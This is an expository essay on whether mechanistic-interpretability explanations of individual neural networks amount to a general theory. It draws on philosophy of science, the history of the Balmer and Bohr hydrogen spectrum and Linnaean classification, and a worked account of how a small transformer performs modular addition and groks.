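# Do Mechanistic Explanations of Individual Neural Networks Add Up to a General Theory?

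## What would turn a set of explained networks into a theory?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts and operations produce its behaviour, for example how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. Researchers have worked this out, in varying detail, for many networks and tasks. A general theory would also cover networks nobody has examined, predicting what researchers will find in them and explaining why. A natural history collects, describes and classifies cases before such a theory exists, or without one.

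### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start random. Training then changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on some examples. No programmer chooses the method the finished network uses, so researchers have to study the network to find it.

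In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) divide a training run into four ingredients: the architecture (how the layers fit together), the data, the task (expressed as a formula for the error), and the learning rule (including the starting weights and settings such as step size). Researchers can inspect all of these and record every number the run produces. On this view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything about them is hidden.

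A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Changing only the seed produces a network with the same architecture and data but different weights. If an explanation of one network fails for others that differ only in seed, it is unlikely to hold for networks that also differ in architecture or data.

A trained network's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate variable in the calculation, that the network represents in those activations. Researchers also use the word for the internal pattern that represents the property or variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing the two meanings. The distinction matters when comparing networks, because two networks could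 represent the same property with quite different patterns. The patterns seldom line up with single neurons. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Many of the circuits researchers have studied are in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Vera Lind" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Vera" again, the head makes "Lind" more likely to come next.

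### Explaining by mechanism, and checking the explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that philosophers have broadly adopted, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation therefore identifies the phenomenon, the parts, what each part does and how the parts are organized. In induction, for example, the phenomenon is that the model continues a sequence that has appeared before. One head, in an earlier layer, attaches to each token a record of the token before it. When the current token is "Vera", the induction head, in a later layer, uses those records to find the token that followed the previous "Vera". The order of the layers matters because the induction head would have no records to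 search if it came first.

An account like this may be plausible but wrong, so researchers test it by ablation. They remove a component, or replace its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and see what the network can no longer do. If the network completes repeated sequences just as well without the supposed induction head, that is strong evidence against the explanation. Correlation is a weaker test because a researcher can often read a property off the activations even when the network doesn't use it. Only an intervention can show whether the network does.

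The test is more demanding for whole circuits. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out the usual criteria. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. A complete circuit also matches the model when the same components are removed from both. For every set of components K inside the circuit C, the difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where M is the full model and F measures performance. Every set is checked because the model may contain a backup component outside the proposed circuit, in which case removing the original from both makes the circuit fail while the model still works. In a minimal circuit, each component makes a difference in at least some condition. It is not always possible to satisfy all the criteria at once, and in practice search algorithms find circuits that come close.

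Passing these tests is a real achievement, but every one of them concerns a single network.

### What the definition of the field leaves open

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes that an explanation counts as valid mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. An ontic explanation refers to real entities in the network rather than convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a continuous chain from cause to effect, and a falsifiable one yields predictions that a test could refute.

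Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "model-level" to distinguish a network from the software system around it, not to make a claim about models in general. A language model, strictly speaking, only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The system that people use also has a procedure for choosing among those tokens, and may add prompts, tools or other models. A model-level explanation covers only the network. It need not apply to a second network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi formally define the field's goal for a network M over a chosen part of its data. Requiring an explanation to be falsifiable doesn't extend it to other networks either, since its predictions can be about the same network on new inputs.

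So a researcher could produce valid explanations of a hundred networks without making a claim about any other network. Such a claim needs a further argument, which the definition neither provides nor rules out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish mechanistic explanations from explanations by general law. A law-based explanation of why a hot metal rod gets longer is that metals expand when heated, while a mechanistic one describes its atoms vibrating harder and moving apart. But they consider the choice between laws and mechanisms a false dichotomy, because laws can help to explain and unify what happens at the lower level.

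### One case or a population

In 1894, the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband distinguished idiographic from nomothetic research. Idiographic research, such as biography, characterizes individual cases. Nomothetic research, such as most epidemiology, looks for claims that hold across a population. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this distinction to interpretability, as does the cognitive scientist Sean Trott.

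Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field seeks general laws but in practice studies particular "model instances", each defined by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Nobody has said what population these instances belong to. An opinion pollster can draw a sample of voters because there is a list of voters, or something close to one, but it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. As a result, someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, cannot say which other models probably contain it, or what would justify the extrapolation.

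An idiographic study may only need to list the heads in the circuit, such as head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. That list is nearly useless for any other network. As Trott points out, the numbering of heads within a layer of a standard transformer is arbitrary, so heads with the same number need not correspond, even in models with the same architecture and data. Nomothetic researchers have to describe the circuit in terms that could apply to more than one network before they can ask how widely the description holds.

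### Four tests of a theory

There is no agreed definition of a scientific theory that would settle the matter for neural networks. The philosophy of explanation does suggest four things to look for:

- Scope: the claims hold for networks beyond the ones from which researchers drew them.
- Prediction: the claims tell researchers what they will find in a network before they examine it, and they turn out right.
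- Unification: findings that looked separate turn out to be instances of one pattern.
- Derivation: the findings follow from the conditions of training.

Scope is hard to establish because a generalization can be true of every case and still be an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which every member of a certain school board in 1964 is bald. That generalization doesn't explain why any member is bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure does explain why a particular sample expanded. If head 1 in layer 3 did the same job in the first five transformers anyone examined, that would very probably be an accident too.

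Hempel wanted every explanation to contain a law, but he never found a satisfactory criterion for telling laws from accidental generalizations, and no later proposal has won general agreement. Biology is an awkward case for him because Mendel's law of segregation has known exceptions, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a law at all. It would be odd to hold explanations of neural networks to a stricter standard than explanations in biology. James Woodward's notion of invariance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes, is more usable. Hooke's law fails when a spring is stretched too far, but it is explanatory within the range of extensions where it correctly gives the force. By the same standard, a claim about circuits can have real scope while covering only a narrow family of networks, provided that its proponents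 can say which family.

Even within one model, a circuit found on one variant of a task may not explain how the model handles another, so calling it "the circuit for this task" can be risky. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of circuits found on different variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each circuit remained faithful on the other's variant. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. Some of these failures may reflect the method used to find the circuits, and the overlap in components was only moderately lower for pairs that failed both ways than for those that succeeded (0.45 against 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1).

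The test of prediction also has a source in Hempel, who held that an explanation shows that the phenomenon was to be expected. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data that prompted it from its "fruitfulness", its success on data that were not available at the time. For a general theory, the new data have to come from a new network. The prediction must also be able to fail. Predicting that an unexamined transformer will contain heads that move information between positions is a weak test, since that is what attention heads do. Predicting which circuit will form, at roughly what depth, and in which networks it will be missing would be a much stronger one.

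But successful prediction can rest on mere correlation, which is one reason to ask for unification as well. Philip Kitcher's account of explanation starts from argument patterns, which are derivations with blanks and instructions for filling them in. He thought science advances by deriving many phenomena from few patterns, "using the same pattern of derivation again and again". The patterns also have to be stringent. "The network learned whatever reduced its error" fails this test because it fits every trained network without constraining any of them.

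Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a mathematical counterpart, which they call co-explanation. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, it is

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

The formula measures how much better E accounts for the observations jointly than one by one. A stack of unrelated case reports on different networks scores zero, because the findings are independent given those reports. This matches fairly closely what people mean by a "mere collection". Oddly, a theory that predicted every finding with certainty would also score zero, since all the probabilities would equal 1. The measure is therefore somewhat useful for comparing partial explanations, but we still need Kitcher's question about how few patterns are needed to explain the findings.

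Unification also has a gap. Newton's laws let an astronomer derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones. Both derivations use the same patterns, yet most people would say that only the first explains anything. Woodward's account handles such cases by requiring counterfactual dependence, which means that an explanation should help answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a straight charged wire partly because it also gives the field that would result if someone bent the wire into a loop.

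The test of derivation applies this requirement to training. A theory should start from the architecture, data, task and learning rule, show why they lead to the circuit that researchers found, and predict which circuit would have formed under other conditions. Researchers can check the prediction by changing the data and training again, which students of evolution can seldom do. Simon and colleagues want something similar from a theory of deep learning. They want it to proceed from first principles and make quantitative claims that experiments can check, but they expect it to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases. This is slightly worrying because the most complete mechanistic explanations come from small networks on artificial tasks, so a theory of training might explain little about the best-understood circuits.

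A body of work can pass some of these tests and fail others. Researchers might find the same circuit in every network of a certain kind without knowing why training produces it. Or they might rigorously derive a circuit for an idealized network that resembles no network in use. I would count either as more than a list of cases but less than a general theory.

### The possible answers

One possible answer is that mechanistic interpretability already has a theory, at least for some family of networks. The field would need results that pass most of the tests within a stated range, but much could remain unknown outside it. A defender would start from evidence such as the presence of induction heads in models of various sizes and their use in many tasks within one model.

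Another view is that the explanations are raw material for a theory that does not exist yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold roughly this position. They rate current circuit research poorly on unification and on general laws, and note that there are often no principles for telling which circuits a network is likely to contain. They quote Poincaré's remark that a heap of stones is not a house. They are optimistic that a theory can be built, and point to research on how networks develop during training as a possible source of the missing principles.

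A more pessimistic reader could hold that the explanations will remain a collection. Perhaps the details of each training run matter so much that little beyond platitudes carries over from one network to the next. The evidence has not ruled this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed among its open questions which insights are specific to one model and whether networks trained on similar tasks form the same features and circuits (the universality hypothesis).

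The remaining answer rejects the demand for a general theory. Philosophers of mechanism have long played down the role of laws, partly because the life sciences seem to have few of them and biologists still explain a great deal. Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a complex system often takes several models that do not reduce to one another, each suited to a different purpose. They judge a way of dividing up a network by whether it helps researchers understand, predict and intervene. If that is the right standard, interpretability could be a successful science even if it failed the test of derivation and did only moderately well on unification. It would still need some scope, because researchers who could not apply any finding from one network to another would have to start again with each new model.

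## How did collections of cases become theory in older sciences?

Older sciences also went through long periods with many well-described cases and no theory. In *The Logic of the Sciences and the Humanities* (1947), the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop treated such a period as a normal part of inquiry. Researchers first analyse a problem to find which facts bear on it. In the second stage, which he called natural history, they observe, describe and classify those facts. They then build a deductive theory, with terms like "electron" that get their meaning from the theory's postulates and not directly from observation. Northrop thought that people who skipped the natural history stage would mostly produce dogmatic, half-formed theories.

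An article in Physics Today proposed a similar sequence for every branch of science, modeled on crystallography and botany. People collect specimens, name their parts, classify them, measure them and finally study how they function together. Northrop's version also requires collectors to know beforehand what problem they are collecting for.

Thomas Kuhn gives a less encouraging account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Before a research community has a paradigm (an achievement that shows its members what the problems are and what a solution looks like), nearly all facts seem equally relevant, and people gather them almost at random. Even a long and careful catalogue can therefore omit an important detail. In one of Kuhn's examples, early writers on electricity rarely mentioned that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod then bounces off. They thought the bounce was a mechanical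 effect, but it was electrical repulsion, which any later theory had to explain.

The best-known insult to this kind of work is that all science is either physics or stamp collecting. People usually attribute the remark to Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, but there is no good evidence that he used those words. Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2015) traces the idea to a 1939 book by the physicist J. D. Bernal, who paraphrased Rutherford two years after his death. Chemistry World's *Mapping a spectrum of developments* objects that the dichotomy is false because physicists have also had to collect plenty of seemingly pointless data. One example is the hydrogen spectrum, which Rutherford's own model of the atom helped to explain.

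### From spectral lines to the atom

Hydrogen gas glows when an electric current passes through it, and a prism separates the light into a few sharp lines. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström measured the wavelengths of the four visible ones. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fitted all four:

wavelength = 364.56 nm × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5, 6.

| n | Balmer's formula (nm) | Ångström's measurement (nm) |
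|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

For n = 7 the formula gives 396.97 nm. Balmer had never heard of a hydrogen line there, and wondered whether the formula had stopped working. A colleague then told him that other observers had already measured that line and several more in the ultraviolet, partly in the light of white stars. The formula therefore succeeded on data that had played no part in its construction. Its scope grew further when the Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg rewrote it as

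1/wavelength = R × (1/2² − 1/n²), with R ≈ 1.097 × 10⁷ per metre.

Putting 3² in place of 2² gives a series of infrared lines, which Friedrich Paschen found in 1908.

Balmer's formula did not explain anything about hydrogen. He chose the constant 364.56 because it fit the measured wavelengths, and he could not explain why squares of whole numbers appeared in the formula.

Niels Bohr supplied one in 1913. He took Rutherford's atom, in which an electron of mass m and charge e circles a much heavier nucleus, and set the electrical attraction equal to the force needed to keep the electron in a circle of radius r at speed v:

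mv²/r = e²/(4πε₀r²),

where ε₀ is a constant that fixes the strength of electrical forces. He then allowed only orbits whose angular momentum is a whole number of units of h/2π, so that mvr = nh/2π, where h is Planck's constant. Solving the two equations for v and r gives the energy of orbit n:

Eₙ = −(me⁴ / 8ε₀²h²) × 1/n².

Bohr's last assumption was that the atom emits light when the electron drops from one allowed orbit to a lower one, and that the light carries off the difference in energy. Light of a given wavelength has energy hc/wavelength, where c is the speed of light. For a drop from orbit n to orbit 2, this gives

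1/wavelength = (me⁴ / 8ε₀²h³c) × (1/2² − 1/n²).

This is Rydberg's version of the formula, with R expressed in quantities that physicists could measure without using hydrogen's spectrum. Modern values of those quantities give 364.5 nm for Balmer's constant. The 1913 values were rougher, and Bohr's figure was about 6 per cent off, which he attributed to experimental error.

Bohr's derivation also applied to cases that Balmer's formula did not cover. For a nucleus with twice the charge, as in a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons, Bohr's equations make R four times as large. Astronomers had ascribed a series of lines to hydrogen, and Bohr reassigned it to helium on these grounds. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016, not 4. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, although it moves slightly, and that correcting for this gave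 4.00163.

There were three separate achievements here: a catalogue of measured lines, a regularity that fit them and predicted more, and a derivation that showed why the regularity held. The third came twenty-eight years after the second. Bohr's model failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and the quantum mechanics of the 1920s kept his energy formula for hydrogen but abandoned the circular orbits. A derivation can therefore get the right number from parts that do not exist, which is awkward for anyone who, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, wants an explanation to be ontic.

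### Animals and minerals

The hydrogen catalogue was unusual because its entries were wavelengths, which later theorists had no reason to reclassify. Most catalogues also contain categories that somebody chose. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus, for example, classified living things and minerals by much the same method in the same work, with very different results.

Linnaeus's *Systema Naturae*, first published in 1735, arranges animals, plants and minerals in classes, orders, genera and species. Many of his animal groups have lasted. Whales, which he put with the mammals in 1758, are still classified as mammals. A century later, Charles Darwin explained why groups within groups were the right format. If species branch off from common ancestors, living species will form nested groups, and closeness within the classification will roughly track closeness of descent.

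Linnaeus relied heavily on outward form to classify minerals, which have no ancestors. At one point he classed rock crystal (silicon dioxide) with saltpetre (potassium nitrate) because both grow as six-sided prisms. The American mineralogist James Dwight Dana used Latin names in the Linnaean style when he began his *System of Mineralogy* in 1837, but in 1850 he replaced that scheme with one based on chemical composition. Many of the specimens and descriptions remained useful even though the categories did not.

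Linnaeus's classification of living things had flaws, as did his classification of stones. He grouped plants largely by counting their stamens and pistils, a method he regarded as artificial, and his class of "worms" lumped together invertebrates that have little to do with one another. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) asks whether a biological classification is natural because it follows form and function or because it captures evolutionary history, since a classification can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

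Nobody in 1760 could have said with certainty which categories would last, but one clue was whether several independent traits picked out the same group. When they do, something real is more likely to hold the group together, even if nobody yet knows what. Animals that nurse their young also have hair, three small bones in each middle ear and a lower jaw with a single bone on each side, so a naturalist could pick any of these traits and arrive at nearly the same group. With minerals, different visible properties give different groups. Ruby and sapphire differ in colour but are both aluminium oxide, while diamond and graphite are both carbon and have almost no visible property in common.

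### What interpretability has catalogued

The most deliberate attempt at a natural history of neural networks began with vision models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed spending thousands of hours on the individual neurons and weights of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The paper made three claims, which it called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in a layer's activations; weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks (the universality hypothesis).

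Their best-documented examples are curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. These come in families whose members each detect the same curve at a different orientation and together cover the full circle. Nobody on the team had expected the high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side does not. They seem to help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. In later layers, the network recognizes dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and units after them respond to both.

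The team also sorted all the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into a taxonomy of "neuron groups", according to the series index, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki.

In language models, researchers have mostly named attention heads for what they do. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and sorted 26 heads into seven classes. "Duplicate token heads" detect that a name has already appeared, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output.

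The largest collections come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few candidate features from a very long list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates their use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. That year Anthropic published a list of about 34 million candidate features from one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, although roughly two thirds never became active on a sample of ten million tokens.

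Olah and colleagues compared their work with early cell biology. According to Science News, the word "cell" dates to 1665, when Robert Hooke used it for what he saw in a slice of cork under a microscope. Olah and colleagues write that the microscope had been little used for about fifty years before Hooke's drawings showed its value, and that the discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result. They modelled their three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong.

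The comparison gives reason for optimism about qualitative work, but less about speed, since 174 years separate Hooke from Schwann. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also depends on the universality hypothesis. If every species had cells with entirely different contents, biologists might reasonably study only a few important species. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" if the strongest form of the hypothesis is true.

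Dmitri Mendeleev's table of the elements was more than a list because it had gaps, and chemists later found elements that filled them. Feature families allow something similar on a small scale. A researcher who finds curve detectors at most orientations has good reason to look for the missing ones. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggests that language models have such families too, for example neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. These neurons could be arranged in a table with tokens as rows and languages as columns. Such a pattern has not been derived from more basic principles, but researchers can still use it to decide where to look next.

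### Discovered or imposed?

Olah describes the work as starting from small pieces "without an a priori theory". His reason is that a researcher who starts with a plausible hypothesis can easily find illusory support for it. Suppose someone expects a vision model to contain a dog-head detector and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect dog heads from the model's activations. By combining features for snouts, fur and eyes, the probe may predict dog heads accurately one layer before the network has formed a dog-head feature.

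The field has already built one catalogue with this problem. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue the information present in networks' activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Most entries were correct about what a probe could extract. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require, so the catalogue was not a list of what the networks used.

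Starting from small pieces leaves the problem in place, because researchers still have to decide what counts as a piece. Williams and colleagues list how to decompose networks into parts among the field's open problems. The neuron is an obvious candidate, but one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The network also has a fairly pure car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads its output across neurons that mainly detect dogs. A catalogue with one entry per neuron would list those neurons as odd dog detectors and miss that together they also carry information about cars.

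The case for treating attention heads as real units is stronger, because the architecture divides the computation among them. Their labels are more doubtful. A researcher who finds a head while studying a task about names will call it a name mover, though it may do something broader on other text.

Sparse autoencoders are the hardest case. Researchers choose the number of features before training the autoencoder, so the figure of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't measure how many features the model contained. Hu and colleagues point out that the resulting features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity, and retraining the autoencoder can change many of them. The features may still be real, but finding one this way is weak evidence that the network itself divides its activity that way.

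The clue from Linnaeus's animals is useful here. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves:

- Images optimized to activate the units contain curves.
- The photographs that activate them most contain curves too.
- Artificial curves activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
- As a curve rotates, one unit falls silent and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
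- The weights leading into the units form a readable algorithm for detecting curves.
- Later units use their output to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- Weights that a person sets by hand, following that algorithm, produce units that behave much like the originals.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) took the last of these further by rebuilding the whole curve-detection algorithm as an artificial network. Some of the methods are questionable on their own. Hu and colleagues note, for example, that optimized images can show compelling structure with only a weak connection to the model's computation. But "curve detector" would be an artefact only if all seven methods misled in the same direction. Few sparse-autoencoder features have been tested nearly as thoroughly, and with millions of them, it is hard to see how they could be without automation.

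Neuroscience suggests that even a well-tested category may end up playing a different role than researchers first expected. In the 1970s researchers found brain cells that respond to faces, and some hoped that such cells would explain how the brain represents objects. Later experiments confirmed that face-selective cells contribute to face perception. By then, though, as Hu and colleagues recount, researchers had moved on to what whole populations of cells represent jointly and how that activity changes over time. Researchers still recognized face cells as a category but no longer treated them as the explanation for how the brain represents objects, and the same could easily happen with curve detectors.

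### Is cataloguing idle?

The physicist Chad Orzel answers the stamp-collecting remark by pointing to Darwin, who studied a wide range of organisms in obsessive detail. Orzel thinks some patterns become clear only after people have collected a vast amount of information. In *Historical science* (1963), the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson counted both describing phenomena and searching for theoretical explanations among the basic activities of science.

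Catalogues also constrain theories. A theory of what vision models learn should now predict high-low frequency detectors, or at least allow for them. Before 2020, a theorist would probably not have known to check for this.

But the charge is partly right. Nineteenth-century spectroscopists measured thousands of lines in the spectra of iron and other elements, but Bohr's derivation required results from other research. He took Planck's constant from the study of heat radiation and the nucleus from Rutherford, who inferred it from the way thin metal foil scatters fast particles. If the analogy holds, finding another ten million features with the same kind of tool may contribute little to a theory of neural networks, and what is missing may come from people who study training rather than circuits.

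Interpretability has also found few regularities across its cases. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. This recurrence is a candidate regularity, but they described the evidence as anecdotal. The finding includes no number, like Balmer's constant, that a derivation would have to reproduce.

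The first layer of vision models comes closest to a full transition from cases to theory. Vision models trained on natural images reliably learn Gabor filters in that layer, small striped patterns that detect edges at one orientation. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct patches of natural photographs with only a few of its elements active at a time, and obtained very similar filters without using labels. This suggests that the filters follow from the statistics of natural images together with a pressure towards sparse codes. The result explains this kind of feature by the conditions that produce it, though it isn't a derivation of InceptionV1's first layer, because InceptionV1 was trained on a different objective. No comparable explanation exists for the dog-head circuit.

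Balmer's choice of element also mattered. Hydrogen has one electron and the simplest spectrum of any atom, and Bohr's model failed for atoms with as few as two electrons. Someone who started with iron because it is more useful would have catalogued many more spectral lines without finding a formula. The closest equivalents to hydrogen in interpretability are small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can try to account for the whole computation.

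## What does it take to explain one network completely?

The best-understood of these arithmetic networks is a one-layer transformer that adds two whole numbers modulo 113, meaning the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it and worked out its method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network has four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 neurons. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

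There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training question correctly but still failed on the others, as it would if it had memorized the answers. Its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent much later, at around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training questions).

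Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on tasks of this kind. It was puzzling because the network already answered the training questions correctly, so it seemed to have little left to learn from them.

### Adding by rotation

The network adds numbers by turning them into angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, a pair of values known as a Fourier feature. This places the numbers around a circle, where adding two numbers means adding their angles. A sum can go past a full turn and still be correct, because the numbers start again from 0 at 113 just as angles repeat after a full turn.

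Writing w for 2πk/113, the network carries out three steps at each of a few frequencies:

1. The embedding, a table that gives each input number its own list of 128 values, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
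3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each candidate answer c, using cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The second step requires multiplying values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input. Two of the four heads roughly compute these products, each at a single frequency. The other two mainly amplify the cosines and sines from the embedding.

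The third step needs no such multiplication, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate c and can be stored in the weights. The score of c is then a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies k, where p is the modulus. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A smaller modulus makes this easy to check by hand. If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at about 154° and 5 is at about 257°. These angles add up to about 411°, which is 51° after subtracting a full turn, the same angle as 1. The candidates score as follows.

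| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score close to the right one at frequency 1 score much lower at frequency 2. With frequency 3, the only other distinct one for p = 7, every wrong answer scores −0.50 in total and the right one scores 3.

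The problem is much worse at p = 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. At frequency 14, the closest are 8 places from the right answer, but frequency 35 gives those answers −0.990. Both frequencies give high scores to wrong answers 16 places away (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives those a negative score. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

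A wide lead for the right answer matters because the loss, the quantity that training reduces, keeps falling as the lead grows, even when every answer is already correct. A network could also widen a tiny lead by making its weights very large, but Nanda and colleagues trained theirs with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step.

Not many frequencies are necessary. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered m frequencies drawn at random and weighted equally, for a modulus n. They proved that the right answer beats every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

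m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 113, this gives four random frequencies at least a 50% chance of a lead above 0.4. The number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

### How the researchers checked it

The first clue was that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the embedding made appreciable use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Five of them mattered in later parts of the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

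Periodic structure would be surprising in a table of memorized answers, but it doesn't show what the network does with the waves. So Nanda and colleagues looked at the weights that turn neuron activity into scores. These weights depend almost entirely on ten directions in that activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Along each direction, a single term, the cosine or sine of the summed angle, explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in neuron activity. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores across all questions and candidate answers, about 1.4 million numbers.

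They then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in neuron activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
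| Replace the scores with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from neuron activity | 5.27 |

The most persuasive results are the ones where deleting everything the explanation didn't mention lowered the loss. If the explanation had left out something useful, the deletions should have hurt the network, so what they removed was apparently noise. Removing the ten directions, by contrast, left the network worse than guessing.

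### Gradual change under a sudden one

Knowing the finished algorithm let the researchers look for traces of it earlier in training. They used two progress measures, Barak and colleagues' earlier term for quantities that change smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

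The two measures divide the run into three phases:

- Memorization, up to about epoch 1,400. Training loss falls, and so does excluded loss, because the network isn't yet using the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network is shifting from memorized answers to the Fourier algorithm, even on questions it already gets right.
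- Cleanup, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply as weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution.

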